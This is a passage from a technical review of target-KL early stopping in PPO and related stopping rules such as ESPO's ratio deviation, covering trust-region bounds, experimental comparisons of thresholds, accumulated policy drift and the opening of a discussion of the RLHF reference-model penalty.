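Three of the four objections apply equally to TRPO. Early stopping, however, lacks TRPO's line search, which checks both the measured KL and the surrogate objective before accepting a policy.

Both checks matter for a guarantee that Achiam and colleagues proved for trust-region updates. If the average KL is at most δ and the surrogate objective is no lower than at the old policy, the return can fall by at most

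√(2δ) × γε / (1−γ)²

where ε is the largest absolute expected advantage of the new policy in any state. KLE-Rollback meets the KL condition as measured, and KLE-Stop narrowly misses it. Neither checks the surrogate objective, although a program could do so cheaply on the whole batch before accepting the policy. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives a possible fall of 1,400ε, so such a check would be useful mainly as a practical safeguard.

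Early stopping can fairly be called an "implicit trust region" if the term means a soft limit on how far each update moves the policy. With small steps and frequent KL checks, the policy that collects the next batch is usually not far past the threshold. The analysis by Su and colleagues gives some support to this weaker reading. In their bound, the errors from policy drift and clipping are proportional to the KL budget, with no sharp boundary between safe and unsafe updates.

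Even if every update stayed within the KL limit, training could still fail. *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* (Lazić, Hao and colleagues, 2021) compares limiting the KL between successive policies with penalizing it. It shows that the constrained method can fail to converge on simple problems, even when it solves every constrained update exactly. Its expected regret, the total reward lost compared with the best policy, then grows in proportion to the length of training. This result doesn't carry over directly to early stopping, because an update may end before the policy has moved as far as the limit allows.

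## Experiments with target-KL stopping on control tasks

The improvement bounds guarantee nothing at the KL targets people use, so the evidence for early stopping has to come from experiments. In *An Empirical Investigation of Early Stopping Optimizations in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Dossa, Huang and colleagues (2021) varied the number of passes and the stopping threshold separately to find out what early stopping adds to a PPO program that already uses clipping. Dossa's thesis gives the full tables.

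### Too many passes, with and without the stop

Dossa and colleagues trained PPO on 11 simulated robotics tasks, from balancing a pole to walking with a humanoid body. They ran each setting with two random seeds, for 2 million environment steps per run. They set the maximum number of passes per iteration, K, to 4, 10, 20, 40 or 80, and ran PPO both without early stopping and with KL thresholds from 0.015 to 0.05. The other settings followed openai/baselines, with a clipping range of 0.2 and a learning rate that started at 0.0003 and fell during training.

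Because the tasks have very different reward scales, they rescaled each task's rewards so that the lowest in any run became 0 and the highest became 1. The table shows the average over all 11 tasks for the last 50 episodes, using KLE-Stop, the variant that keeps the policy that crossed the threshold. The last column gives the average number of passes PPO actually made in the first 500,000 steps when K was 80.

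| Threshold | K = 4 | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 40 | K = 80 | Passes made at K = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no stopping | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 80 |
| 0.015 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 4.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 6.2 |
| 0.025 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 8.5 |
| 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 10.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 16.9 |

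Without stopping, the score peaked at 10 passes and was less than half as high at 80. Dossa calls this "catastrophic unlearning", because the agents first learned a useful policy and then lost it. With stopping, PPO scored between 0.59 and 0.73 at 80 passes, about as well as ordinary PPO with a well-chosen number of passes.

A maximum of 80 passes (K = 80) is extreme for a PPO implementation that uses minibatches. With 32 minibatches per pass, it would allow 2,560 gradient steps on each batch. Few people would choose such a setting without early stopping, so the improvement from early stopping at K = 80 is weak evidence of how much it would help an ordinary user.

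Once the rule was on, K hardly mattered because raising it added few passes. At a threshold of 0.015, raising the maximum, K, from 10 to 80 increased the average number of passes only from 3.8 to 4.5. However, these counts cover only the first quarter of training, and PPO makes more passes later, as the learning rate falls.

The rule also seems to do more than reduce the average number of passes. With a threshold of 0.05 and K = 80, PPO made about 17 passes per iteration early on and more later, and it scored 0.73, compared with 0.52 for a fixed 20 passes. The rule probably helped because it shortens only the updates that move the policy most.

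A fixed number of passes also has to suit the task. Without stopping, 4 passes gave the highest reward on three of the 11 tasks, 20 gave the highest on two, and 10 was best or tied for best on the other six. Some tasks punished a poor choice far more than others:

| Task, without stopping | K = 4 | K = 10 | K = 20 | K = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,071 | 3,165 | 446 | 4 |
| Walker2d | 4,203 | 3,742 | 1,568 | 475 |
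| HalfCheetah | 2,650 | 1,626 | 1,470 | 284 |
| Thrower | −65 | −64 | −83 | −64 |

### Gains over a well-chosen number of passes

At K = 10, the openai/baselines default, the benefit of stopping is much less clear. Runs with the five thresholds averaged 0.67, against 0.65 without stopping, and two of the five thresholds did worse than no stopping. In Dossa's task-by-task comparison at a threshold of 0.03, stopping lowered the reward slightly on three of the 11 tasks and raised it considerably on some others, including Ant, Hopper and Walker2d.

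With two runs per setting, small differences in these tables mean little. At K = 4 and a threshold of 0.05, the rule cancelled only about 2% of the passes in the first quarter of training, so those runs were almost ordinary PPO. Yet they scored 0.62 with KLE-Stop and 0.66 with KLE-Rollback, against 0.54 for ordinary PPO. Chance variation of about 0.1 is a more likely explanation than the few cancelled passes being unusually harmful. Variation of that size could also explain any gain at K = 10, but not the gap at K = 80, where the lowest of ten stopped settings scored 0.57 and ordinary PPO scored 0.31.

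KLE-Rollback, which restores the policy from before the pass that crossed the threshold, did no better than KLE-Stop, which only stops. Across the 25 combinations of threshold and K, KLE-Stop scored higher in 19, KLE-Rollback scored higher in four, and two were ties. KLE-Stop averaged 0.67 and KLE-Rollback 0.61, so any harm from overshooting the threshold was too small to show up here. The gap was 0.08 at a threshold of 0.015 and 0.03 at 0.05. This is consistent with rollback discarding useful training, since one pass of four or five is a much larger share of an update than one of 17.

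The percentages in the thesis's text don't match its table. The text gives ordinary PPO 50.63% of the best reward at K = 4, 72.58% at K = 10 and 20.08% at K = 80, where the table has 0.54, 0.65 and 0.31. For the stopped runs at K = 80, the text gives a range of 55.84% to 76.89%, where the table has 0.57 to 0.73 for the two variants together. Both sets of numbers support the same conclusion, but those in the text make the harm from too many passes look larger.

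In the table, raising the threshold from 0.015 to 0.05 at K = 80 increased the average number of passes 3.7-fold. If all gradient steps pointed the same way, the KL would grow with the square of the number of passes, and a threshold 3.3 times as high would allow only 1.8 times as many. Later passes therefore seem to move the policy less, or in less consistent directions, than the first ones.

### A narrow best threshold on three tasks

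Mustafaoglu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Optimize Wider, Not Deeper*, found a much stronger dependence on the threshold. They mainly study a different remedy for noisy updates. They train several copies of the policy on the same batch, each with the minibatches in a different order, and combine them into one policy. One version averages the network weights. The other, CAPO, combines the copies' action distributions, giving more weight to the more confident copies, and trains a single network to match the result.

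The experiments tested how each method depends on early stopping, using four settings on three tasks, with three runs of 1 million steps each. PPO made at most 10 passes of 32 minibatches over each batch of 4,096 steps, and the learning rate fell linearly from 0.0003 to zero. The table gives the mean return ± standard error.

| Task | Method | Setting 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
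| HalfCheetah | PPO | 1,475 ± 114 | 2,922 ± 756 | 2,166 ± 346 | 1,355 ± 56 |
| | weight averaging | 2,522 ± 992 | 1,579 ± 30 | 2,532 ± 814 | 1,943 ± 399 |
| | CAPO | 2,274 ± 676 | 2,361 ± 821 | 1,967 ± 282 | 2,307 ± 664 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 664 ± 94 | 3,281 ± 339 | 1,204 ± 188 | 1,454 ± 254 |
| | weight averaging | 3,160 ± 1,100 | 4,408 ± 242 | 3,955 ± 189 | 2,490 ± 776 |
| | CAPO | 3,444 ± 714 | 3,371 ± 675 | 3,345 ± 505 | 3,680 ± 578 |
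| Ant | PPO | 295 ± 78 | 2,142 ± 28 | 823 ± 89 | 406 ± 34 |
| | weight averaging | 1,552 ± 258 | 2,367 ± 123 | 2,224 ± 346 | 1,701 ± 187 |
| | CAPO | 1,851 ± 203 | 2,676 ± 344 | 2,643 ± 104 | 2,304 ± 197 |

Setting 0 almost certainly means that early stopping was off. PPO's returns at setting 0 are close to those at 0.08, a threshold high enough that it would rarely stop an update. They are also fairly close to PPO's returns at the usual clipping range in a separate clipping experiment (1,568 on HalfCheetah, 932 on Walker2d and 316 on Ant). In that experiment, widening the clipping range from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the return on Ant from 503 to 68. Clipping could hardly matter that much under a literal threshold of zero, which would end nearly every update after one step or pass, while the probability ratios were still close to 1.

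On this reading, a threshold of 0.02 raised PPO's return about sevenfold on Ant and fivefold on Walker2d, and doubling the threshold to 0.04 removed most of the gain. These differences are many times their standard errors, although three runs give only a rough estimate of those errors. The HalfCheetah results are less certain, because the difference between 0.02 and 0.04 is smaller than its standard error and the gain over no stopping is only about twice its standard error.

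Early stopping also changes the comparison with averaging. With the stop off, CAPO's return was 1.5 times PPO's on HalfCheetah, 5.2 times on Walker2d and 6.3 times on Ant. With the threshold at 0.02, the ratios were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. So a suitable threshold gave PPO most of what CAPO offered on these tasks, without CAPO's fourfold gradient computation. But CAPO worked acceptably at every threshold, which is an advantage for someone who can't tune one. *Proximal Policy Optimization Suffices for On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Bouftini and Benzaouia, 2026) argues more broadly that many reported improvements on PPO came largely from comparisons with poorly tuned versions of it.

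It is unclear whether PPO used target-KL stopping in the main comparison by Mustafaoglu and colleagues, which ran each method eight times. PPO scored 2,142 on Ant, exactly its score with the threshold at 0.02, but 1,604 on HalfCheetah, close to its score with the stop off. The list of PPO settings contains no KL target. In the same comparison, PPO with 40 passes scored 232 on Ant. That collapse suggests the stop was off in at least those runs, since Dossa and colleagues saw no such collapse at 40 or 80 passes with the stop on.

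Mustafaoglu and colleagues also offer an explanation for why extra passes hurt. They split each update into a part along the natural gradient, the direction that gains most per unit of KL, and a remainder that adds KL without improving the surrogate objective to first order. On Hopper, they measured the last update of runs with different numbers of passes:

| Passes | Return | Share of KL along the natural gradient |
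|---|---|---|
| 2 | 884 | 20% |
| 4 | 2,222 | 22% |
| 10 | 3,210 | 24% |
| 15 | 3,054 | 25% |
| 20 | 1,584 | 21% |
| 40 | 1,296 | 13% |

The return peaked at 10 passes, as it did on Hopper in Dossa's thesis. Going from 10 to 40 passes roughly doubled the useful part of the KL and quadrupled the wasted part. Mustafaoglu and colleagues recommend KL early stopping to PPO users because it avoids the passes with the worst ratio of useful to wasted KL. Even at the best ratio, though, three quarters of the KL was wasted, and their own method is meant to cancel this waste by averaging.

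### Tuning the threshold for a hundred robots

*Universal Morphology Control via Contextual Modulation* provides evidence from much larger training runs. Xiong, Beck and Whiteson trained a single policy to control 100 simulated robots with different bodies, for 100 or 200 million steps depending on the environment. They started from MetaMorph, an existing system whose code included early stopping with a KL threshold of 0.2, which was seldom reached.

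MetaMorph also used the inconsistent dropout described earlier, with a new mask at each update. When Xiong and colleagues removed it, performance dropped sharply, and early stopping at the original threshold did not prevent this. In the iteration they examined, the distribution of probability ratios stayed stable from pass to pass with dropout but shifted a great deal without it. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 or 0.05 restored roughly the original performance without dropout, though MetaMorph stayed ahead in two of the five environments.

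They then chose a threshold of either 0.03 or 0.05 for each of four versions of their system in each environment. On flat ground, 0.05 was best for all four versions, and on an incline it was best for three. In the other three environments (exploring an arena, crossing varied terrain and avoiding obstacles), 0.03 was always best. The best threshold depended mostly on the environment and hardly at all on the network design.

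Xiong and colleagues did not search further because they had found that smaller thresholds usually stopped the updates too early and larger ones let the policy move too far, both of which hurt performance. They give no figures for those trials. Noise in the KL estimate may have caused some of the early stops at small thresholds, because they compute it on one minibatch before every gradient step, using the noisier estimator, k1.

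### Evidence about drift

All of these experiments measured return, but only some measured how far the policy moved. Dossa plotted the KL during training and found that, without early stopping, it rose steeply at K = 40 and 80 as reward fell. This is direct evidence of large update drift, the distance between the old and new policy within one iteration, but it doesn't prove that the drift caused the failure. K also sets the number of passes for the critic, so an overtrained critic could have contributed.

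Mustafaoglu and colleagues explain the results of their threshold experiment by saying that 0.02 prevents a catastrophic overshoot without being too cautious. This is plausible, but it is an inference, because they report only returns, not the KL at each threshold or the number of passes PPO made. Sun and colleagues measured both ratios and returns, and on the four tasks where KL stopping kept the ratios bounded, it also raised the returns.

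*Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) reports the KL between the old and new policy at every iteration on four simulated robotics tasks. It compares PPO and TRPO with its own method, Rejection-Gated Policy Optimization (RGPO), which uses an adaptive KL penalty. TRPO's KL stayed at its limit of 0.01, RGPO's stayed just below 0.04, and PPO's often spiked above 0.04 with 10 passes. RGPO achieved higher final returns than TRPO despite moving the policy further at each iteration, so a low KL is not by itself evidence of good training. It is even weaker evidence in runs with early stopping, because the rule ends the updates whenever the KL gets high.

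These measurements concern update drift. None of them compares the policy late in training with a fixed earlier one, so they don't show whether the rule limits accumulated drift.

### How sensitive PPO is to the target

Dossa and colleagues recommend early stopping as a convenient alternative to tuning K, and the thesis adds that results depend less on the threshold than on K. Mustafaoglu and colleagues call PPO on Ant extremely sensitive to the threshold. *Universal Morphology Control* reports a significant influence too, and even cites Dossa and colleagues in support. The experiments differ in several ways that affect the comparison:

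| | Dossa and colleagues | Mustafaoglu and colleagues | *Universal Morphology Control via Contextual Modulation* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | average of 11 tasks | 3 separate tasks | 5 separate environments |
| Runs per setting | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Environment steps | 2 million | 1 million | 100 or 200 million |
| Maximum passes | 4 to 80 | 10 | as in MetaMorph |
| Learning rate | 0.0003, decaying | 0.0003, decaying | as in MetaMorph |
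| Thresholds | 0.015 to 0.05, and off | 0.02 to 0.08, and off | 0.03 and 0.05 |
| Best threshold | 0.05 on average | 0.02 on all three tasks | 0.03 or 0.05 |

Some of the disagreement is about what "sensitive" means. In Dossa's table, changing the threshold at K = 80 moved KLE-Stop's score by 0.14, while changing K without stopping moved the score by 0.34. The score was less sensitive to the threshold than to K, but the threshold can still matter. The sevenfold range on Ant includes the runs with the stop off. Among the three actual thresholds, the range is about fivefold.

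Averaging over 11 tasks can also hide a strong effect on one of them. If a higher threshold cut the normalised score on Ant from 0.8 to 0.15 and left the other scores unchanged, the average would fall by only 0.06, which is less than the likely error from using two runs. The thesis gives per-task results for its stopped runs only at a threshold of 0.03, so they can't rule out such an effect.

The range of thresholds explains less, because the two ranges overlap. KLE-Stop's average score over all values of K rose from 0.65 to 0.71 as the threshold increased from 0.02 to 0.05, while PPO's return on Ant in the newer experiment fell by more than half between 0.02 and 0.04. In each experiment, the best threshold was at one end of the range tested, so neither result shows where the optimum lies.

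The studies differ more in how PPO performed with 10 passes and no stopping. On Ant, its return was 3,165 in Dossa's runs and 295 in those of Mustafaoglu and colleagues. A threshold of 0.05 has little to correct when 10 passes already work well. At K = 10, it cancelled only about a fifth of the passes in the first quarter of Dossa's runs. If 10 passes ruin the policy, the return depends heavily on the threshold, because it determines how much of the damage is prevented.

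The learning rate and clipping range can't easily explain this difference, since both experiments used the same clipping range and started with a learning rate of 0.0003 that fell during training. But Dossa's runs were twice as long, and the code normalized observations and scaled rewards, which Mustafaoglu and colleagues don't list among their settings. Dossa also lists an entropy coefficient of 0.2, where Mustafaoglu and colleagues used zero. Rewarding randomness keeps the policy's standard deviation higher, so the same shift in its average action produces a smaller KL. No experiment has changed these details one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

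Bouftini and Benzaouia argue that PPO's optimization settings jointly determine the size of an update, which makes each hard to tune alone. That would explain why a threshold carries over poorly from one program to another. Measured KLs also vary between programs. The ICLR Blog Track post reported values that generally stayed below 0.02, while PPO's KL often exceeded 0.04 in *Beyond Importance Sampling*. A threshold of 0.03 would almost never trigger in the first case but would trigger often in the second.

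OpenAI's Spinning Up stops updates at 1.5 times its target KL, which gives a default threshold of 0.015. This equals the lowest of the five thresholds that Dossa and colleagues tested, and it had the lowest average score for both variants. However, Sun and colleagues improved returns with an even lower threshold of 0.01.

For a new task, it is sensible to log the KL for a few iterations with the stop off to see which thresholds would trigger, and then compare two or three of them, such as 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05. This still takes some tuning, but less work than tuning the number of passes for every task. Bouftini and Benzaouia reduce the work further with a stopping rule based on a different quantity, but they found that even its threshold has to change with the number of trajectory batches collected.

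## Stopping on quantities other than KL

A stopping test can measure how far the policy has moved with quantities other than the KL divergence. The certified test by Su and colleagues uses the distance between the two policies' parameters. Early Stopping Policy Optimization (ESPO), by Sun and colleagues, uses the average distance of the probability ratios from 1. It also drops clipping, so it relies on the stop to limit each update. *ESPO* by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describes an unrelated method with the same name, which cuts off failing outputs while a language model generates its training data.

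### Ratio deviation

ESPO maximizes the plain surrogate objective, the average of r × A. In the listing by Sun and colleagues, the program draws samples from the batch, takes a gradient step on them and then computes their ratio deviation:

D = average of |r − 1|

If D is above 0.25, the program stops updating on that batch and keeps the new policy, as KLE-Stop does. Otherwise it continues, for at most 20 passes.

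Ratio deviation is total variation in another form. In a single state, the average over the old policy's actions is

Σ old(a) × |new(a)/old(a) − 1| = Σ |new(a) − old(a)| = 2 × TV

D therefore estimates twice the average total variation across the batch. A threshold of 0.25 allows an average total variation of 0.125, which is how much a two-action policy changes if it moves from 50:50 to 62.5:37.5 in every state.

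For small changes, D grows in proportion to the distance the policy has moved, while the KL grows with the square of that distance. Doubling ESPO's threshold therefore lets the policy move about twice as far, whereas doubling a KL threshold lets it move only about 41% further.

The two measures also increase by different amounts when an action becomes much less likely under the new policy. In a minibatch of 64, one action with a probability ratio of 0.007 is enough to trigger a KL stop at 0.015, but it adds only 0.016 to the average D, which has a threshold of 0.25.

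Similarly, in the earlier example of two updates with the same mean KL, D is 0.14 for the even change and only 0.009 for the one concentrated in a few states. ESPO's test is therefore much less likely to react to a drastic change in a few states.

### The bound behind ESPO

Sun and colleagues justify ratio deviation with a new lower bound on the return:

J(new) ≥ J(old) + [L − C × D] / (1−γ), where C = ξγ/(1−γ)

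As before, L is the surrogate objective and ξ is the largest absolute advantage. Here D is the true average over the old policy's states and actions. A program can estimate it from a batch, unlike the maximum total variation in TRPO's bound.

The penalty is needed because the surrogate uses the old policy's states. The resulting error is at most the difference between the two policies' state distributions, multiplied by the new policy's largest expected advantage in any state. The proof bounds the difference by γD/(1−γ), because changed actions lead to changed states and the effect carries over to later steps, and it bounds the largest expected advantage by ξ.

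The second limit is crude and greatly weakens the bound. Since advantages average to zero under the old policy, L equals the average of (r − 1) × A, which is at most ξD. The penalty term is ξD × γ/(1−γ). The maximum of L and the penalty are both proportional to D, so a smaller update doesn't help. The bound can guarantee an improvement only if γ is below ½, which is an effective horizon of less than two steps. With the γ of 0.99 used in the experiments, the penalty is at least 99 times the surrogate gain for an update of any size.

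TRPO's bound avoids this because its penalty shrinks with the square of the update. A sharper version of Sun and colleagues' proof would too, since the new policy's expected advantage also shrinks as the two policies get closer. But bounding that advantage in every state would bring back the maximum over states, which they wanted to avoid. The theorem therefore supports monitoring D but doesn't justify a threshold of 0.25 or any other value.

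The theoretical coefficient would make the steps too small, so Sun and colleagues replace the penalty with a limit on D, as TRPO does with the KL. They argue that one fixed limit can suit many tasks because normalizing the advantages keeps C roughly constant. In their tests, the choice of limit was crucial, although 0.25 generally did well.

They also tried a penalty on |r − 1| with an adjustable coefficient, which clearly outperformed clipped PPO on Humanoid. For a single sample, such a penalty works quite differently from a stop. If the advantage is smaller in size than the coefficient, moving the ratio away from 1 lowers the sample's objective. If the advantage is larger, moving the ratio in the direction the advantage favors keeps raising the objective, however far the ratio has already moved.

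### Results on simulated robots

Sun and colleagues tested ESPO on six MuJoCo tasks and on three humanoid tasks (standing, walking and running) from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated control problems. They ran each method five times and compared ESPO with three others:

- clipped PPO, with the best clipping range from a search and a learning rate that fell to zero
- the same method with a KL stop at 0.01, a value they took from reports on OpenAI's Spinning Up version
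- TRPO with its original settings

ESPO beat clipped PPO and TRPO by a large margin on the MuJoCo tasks Ant, Humanoid, HumanoidStandup and Walker2d. Clipped PPO levelled off after about a million steps on these tasks, while ESPO was still improving. The paper reports the results as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

Adding the KL stop to clipped PPO achieved much of ESPO's gain over clipped PPO. It kept the ratios bounded and significantly raised returns on Ant, HalfCheetah, Humanoid and HumanoidStandup. Three of these are among the four tasks where ESPO had a large advantage. The fourth is Walker2d, where the paper doesn't report a significant improvement from the KL stop.

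ESPO significantly outperformed every other method on all three DeepMind humanoid tasks, which TRPO failed to learn. ESPO also limited the ratio deviation better than clipped PPO did, with or without the KL stop, and kept the deviation almost constant. This suggests that the stop ended most updates near the threshold, so their size depended more on the threshold than on the number of passes.

The PPO paper reported poor scores without clipping, but that test did not stop updates early. ESPO shows that multiple passes on the unclipped surrogate can work well if the program stops them in time.

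### Training with ten workers

Large PPO runs often collect data with several workers, which average their gradients and apply the same update. In distributed ESPO, each worker computes its own ratio deviation, and the updates stop only when the lowest deviation exceeds the threshold. Sun and colleagues tried other ways of combining the deviations and found that the minimum worked best.

Using the minimum makes the rule more permissive. Suppose ten workers each estimate D from 64 samples, and the mean of a Gaussian policy has shifted by the same amount in every state. The lowest estimate would typically be about 15% below the true value, so updates would continue until the true D was about 0.29 instead of 0.25. This partly offsets the tendency of repeated noisy tests to stop the updates too early, which may be one reason the minimum did well.

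Sun and colleagues compared one worker with ten on the four largest MuJoCo problems, training for 50 million steps. Clipped PPO did much better with ten workers than with one on Ant, Humanoid and HumanoidStandup. Given the same number of samples, single-worker ESPO still beat both ten-worker PPO and ten-worker ESPO on the two humanoid tasks. On Ant, single-worker ESPO did worse than ten-worker PPO, and ten-worker ESPO about matched it. Sun and colleagues suggest that averaging gradients over many workers reduces noise, which may matter more on Ant.

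### Whether ratio deviation is a tighter measure

To compare the two stopping rules directly, Sun and colleagues searched for the best KL threshold and found that 0.05 generally did best. They report that a deviation limit of 0.25 consistently outperformed KL limits of 0.05 and 0.01. (The caption to these results lists other values: KL limits of 0.05 and 0.10 and a deviation limit of 0.30.) Their proposed explanation is that ratio deviation is always tighter than the KL, because

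D² ≤ 2 × KL

D is at most √(2 × KL) by Pinsker's inequality, because D is twice the average total variation. This doesn't make a limit on D stricter than a limit on KL, since KL can be infinite even when D is small. D is tighter only in that it appears directly in the improvement bound, so replacing it with √(2 × KL) would weaken the bound. That can hardly explain the higher returns, since neither form of the bound guarantees improvement at γ = 0.99.

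Each rule's strictness depends on its threshold. The table converts the KL limits into ratio deviations. The middle column gives the largest deviation the inequality allows, and the last column gives the deviation when the mean of a Gaussian policy shifts equally in every state and its spread stays the same.

| Stopping threshold | Largest possible D | D for an equal Gaussian shift |
|---|---|---|
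| KL 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| KL 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| KL 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| D 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the main experiments, the KL stop at 0.01 therefore allowed a much smaller policy change than ESPO's stop. For an equal Gaussian shift, ESPO let the policy move more than twice as far. ESPO's higher returns could come from larger updates, the absence of clipping or the new measure, and the comparison cannot separate the three.

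The measured updates still differed with a KL limit of 0.05, although it looks like a much closer match. Sun and colleagues found that the range of the ratios was similar under the two rules, but the average deviation was much smaller with the KL stop. ESPO therefore moved the policy *further* on average, whereas a tighter limit would have moved it less. *Beyond Importance Sampling* similarly attributes TRPO's lower returns partly to taking only one step per batch under a strict KL limit.

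Sun and colleagues suggest that ESPO changes the policy more uniformly across samples. But given the same starting policy, batch and minibatch order, both rules would make the same updates and differ only in when they stop. The stopping point could still affect uniformity. If the KL is 0.5 in a tenth of the states and zero in the rest, the mean is 0.05 and the KL rule would stop training. For a Gaussian shift, D is then only about 0.08, so ESPO would continue, and the policy would have time to change in the other states.

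Noise could produce the same result without any difference in uniformity. Sun and colleagues' formula for the KL stop is the average of log(old/new), the noisy k1 estimator. Suppose each test uses 64 samples and a Gaussian policy has reached a true KL of 0.02, where D is 0.16. The k1 estimate then has about an 11% chance of exceeding 0.05 on each test, and about a 70% chance of doing so at least once in ten independent tests. An estimate of D from the same number of samples would almost never exceed 0.25. The KL rule would therefore often stop while the true KL was well below its limit, leaving a smaller average deviation, as the experiment found. Using k3 instead of k1 might remove much of this difference.

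### What a fair comparison would need

An experiment to isolate the effect of the stopping measure would have to run both stopping rules with and without clipping. Both rules would need the same learning rate, maximum number of passes and number of samples per test. The KL should be computed with k3 or, since these policies are Gaussian, with the exact formula.

A fair comparison also requires thresholds with similar effects. One can adjust them until both rules produce the same average ratio deviation and then compare returns, or search equally over each rule's thresholds on some tasks and test the chosen values on others. Sun and colleagues chose a ratio-deviation threshold of 0.25 because it worked well across their control tasks, but took the KL threshold in their main comparison from earlier reports. Using a single threshold from earlier work can make a weak baseline, since PPO was sensitive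 to the threshold on Ant in an experiment by Mustafaoglu and colleagues.

Normalization should also match across the methods compared. Sun and colleagues found that normalizing observations and rewards made little difference on Ant but a large one on Humanoid, so a baseline without it could lose on Humanoid for reasons unrelated to stopping. Reporting how many gradient steps each rule allowed would also help. If the rules performed equally well when the policy had moved equally far, the practical advantages of ratio deviation would be its lower noise and how easily its threshold carries over between tasks.

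### Comparing whole trajectories

To make PPO's interdependent settings easier to tune, Bouftini and Benzaouia propose a stopping rule based on trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that the old and new policies generate. A single threshold controls the size of the update.

Small changes in a policy's action probabilities add up over an episode. The KL between two policies' distributions over whole trajectories is the sum of the expected KLs at each step, so a KL of 0.01 at every step comes to 0.1 over 10 steps and 10 over 1,000. The average KL per action is 0.01 in both cases, even though the policies have far more opportunity to end up in different states in the longer episode.

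Bouftini and Benzaouia also found a scaling law relating the best threshold to the number of trajectory batches collected, which further reduces the tuning needed. Noisy updates are a reason to expect such a relation. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) treats each PPO iteration as a step in a noisy optimization process. In an experiment with 512 simulated body shapes, performance leveled off below its potential when iterations changed the policy too much. When they changed it too little, the budget ran out before training was finished.

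The same work reproduces this pattern on a toy problem where the effect of the step size is easy to calculate. The task is to minimize the squared length of a vector of 50 numbers by gradient descent with random noise. With a learning rate of 0.1, the vector settles at a typical distance of 0.5 from the optimum, and with 0.01 it settles at 0.15. Averaging ten independent gradients per step reduces the distance at the higher rate to 0.16, so ten times as much data per step makes a step ten times as large about equally safe. By this reasoning, a stopping threshold should rise with the number of batches behind each update. If the extra batches instead go into more updates, the threshold can be lower, because each update needs to change the policy less.

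This may also explain why ten workers didn't always help ESPO. If each worker collects as much data per iteration as a single worker would, ten workers make only a tenth as many updates from the same number of samples. A threshold tuned for one worker could then be too low for ten, even with the slightly more permissive minimum rule.

Bouftini and Benzaouia report that PPO with their criterion outperformed earlier policy-gradient methods on continuous control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. They take this as evidence that many reported improvements over PPO came from weak baselines. But their PPO has a new stopping rule that the earlier baselines lacked, so its success doesn't prove that those baselines could have done as well with better values for their existing settings. Still, the rule changes only when the updates stop, which suggests that badly sized updates, more than a flaw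 in PPO's objective, limited the baselines' performance.

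## Drift that accumulates over many updates

Target-KL early stopping compares the new policy with the old one, and PPO replaces the old policy after every iteration. The KL estimate therefore restarts from zero each time, however far the policy has moved since training began. As a result, the rule restrains update drift, the distance the policy moves in one iteration, but doesn't limit accumulated drift, its distance from a fixed earlier policy.

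### How small updates add up

Take a Gaussian policy with a fixed standard deviation σ. An update that shifts its mean by m has a KL of m²/(2σ²), so an update that ends at a KL of δ shifts the mean by σ√(2δ). Suppose every iteration ends at exactly δ. The KL between the first policy and the one after N updates then depends on the directions of the shifts:

- If all the shifts go the same way, the mean moves by Nσ√(2δ), and the total KL is N²δ.
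- If the directions are random and independent, the squared shifts add up on average, and the total KL is about Nδ.

With δ = 0.01 and N = 100, the total KL is 100 in the one-way case and 1 in the random case. In the one-way case, the mean has moved by 14 standard deviations, so the final policy almost never takes an action the first would have taken. In the random case, the mean has typically moved by 1.4 standard deviations. The KL log would show 0.01 for every iteration in both cases. A million-step run with Stable-Baselines3's default settings has 488 iterations, which raises the totals to about 2,400 and 4.9.

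For other kinds of policy, the KL from the first policy to the last can exceed N²δ. If a policy chooses between two actions at 50:50, ten updates with a KL of 0.01 each can take it to about 99:1. The KL from the first policy to the last is then 1.6, while N²δ is 1.

A lower target only slows the drift. If the target is a quarter as large, a policy that keeps moving in one direction needs twice as many updates to drift the same distance.

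### How straight the path is in practice

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained language models with PPO and tracked the KL from the initial model. Without a penalty on it, that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, the pattern expected when updates keep moving the policy in the same direction.

Robot training gave a result between the two patterns. In *Simple Flow Gradient*, Tang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned robot policies that had first learned from demonstrations. After each episode, they measured how much the update had changed the policy's actions and scaled the update down if the change exceeded a bound. They did not use PPO or a KL limit. On a task of hanging up a tool, 445 updates of size 0.01 moved the policy 1.00 from its starting point. Updates all in the same direction would have moved it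 4.45, and a random walk about 0.21.

They also compared this bound with an anchor, a penalty for departing from the demonstrated actions. These runs used a higher learning rate and a bound of 0.05:

| Limit on the policy | Total path length | Final distance from the start |
|---|---|---|
| none | about 1,400 | 3.3 |
| bound on each episode's update | 80 | 2.3 |
| anchor | about 430 | about 1.1 |

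The bound cut the path length by 94% but the final distance by only 30%. The anchor allowed a much longer path but kept the policy closer to its start.

At the lower learning rate, Tang and colleagues added a strong anchor to the bound to keep the policy close to its starting point, and the final success rate fell from 0.90 to 0.24 on the tool task and from 0.99 to 0.13 on a kitchen task. The reward in these tasks was actual success, so the policy had no faulty reward to exploit and needed to move away from its starting point to improve. Accumulated drift is a concern when the starting policy has abilities worth keeping or when the reward is reliable only near that policy.

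### The penalty towards a reference model

Both conditions are common in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training language models. People compare pairs of responses, and a network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences. The language model is the policy, and its training reward is the reward model's score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that RLHF starts from a capable model and therefore needs something to stop the optimization from drifting too far from that model.

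The usual solution is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

reward = score − β × (log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x))

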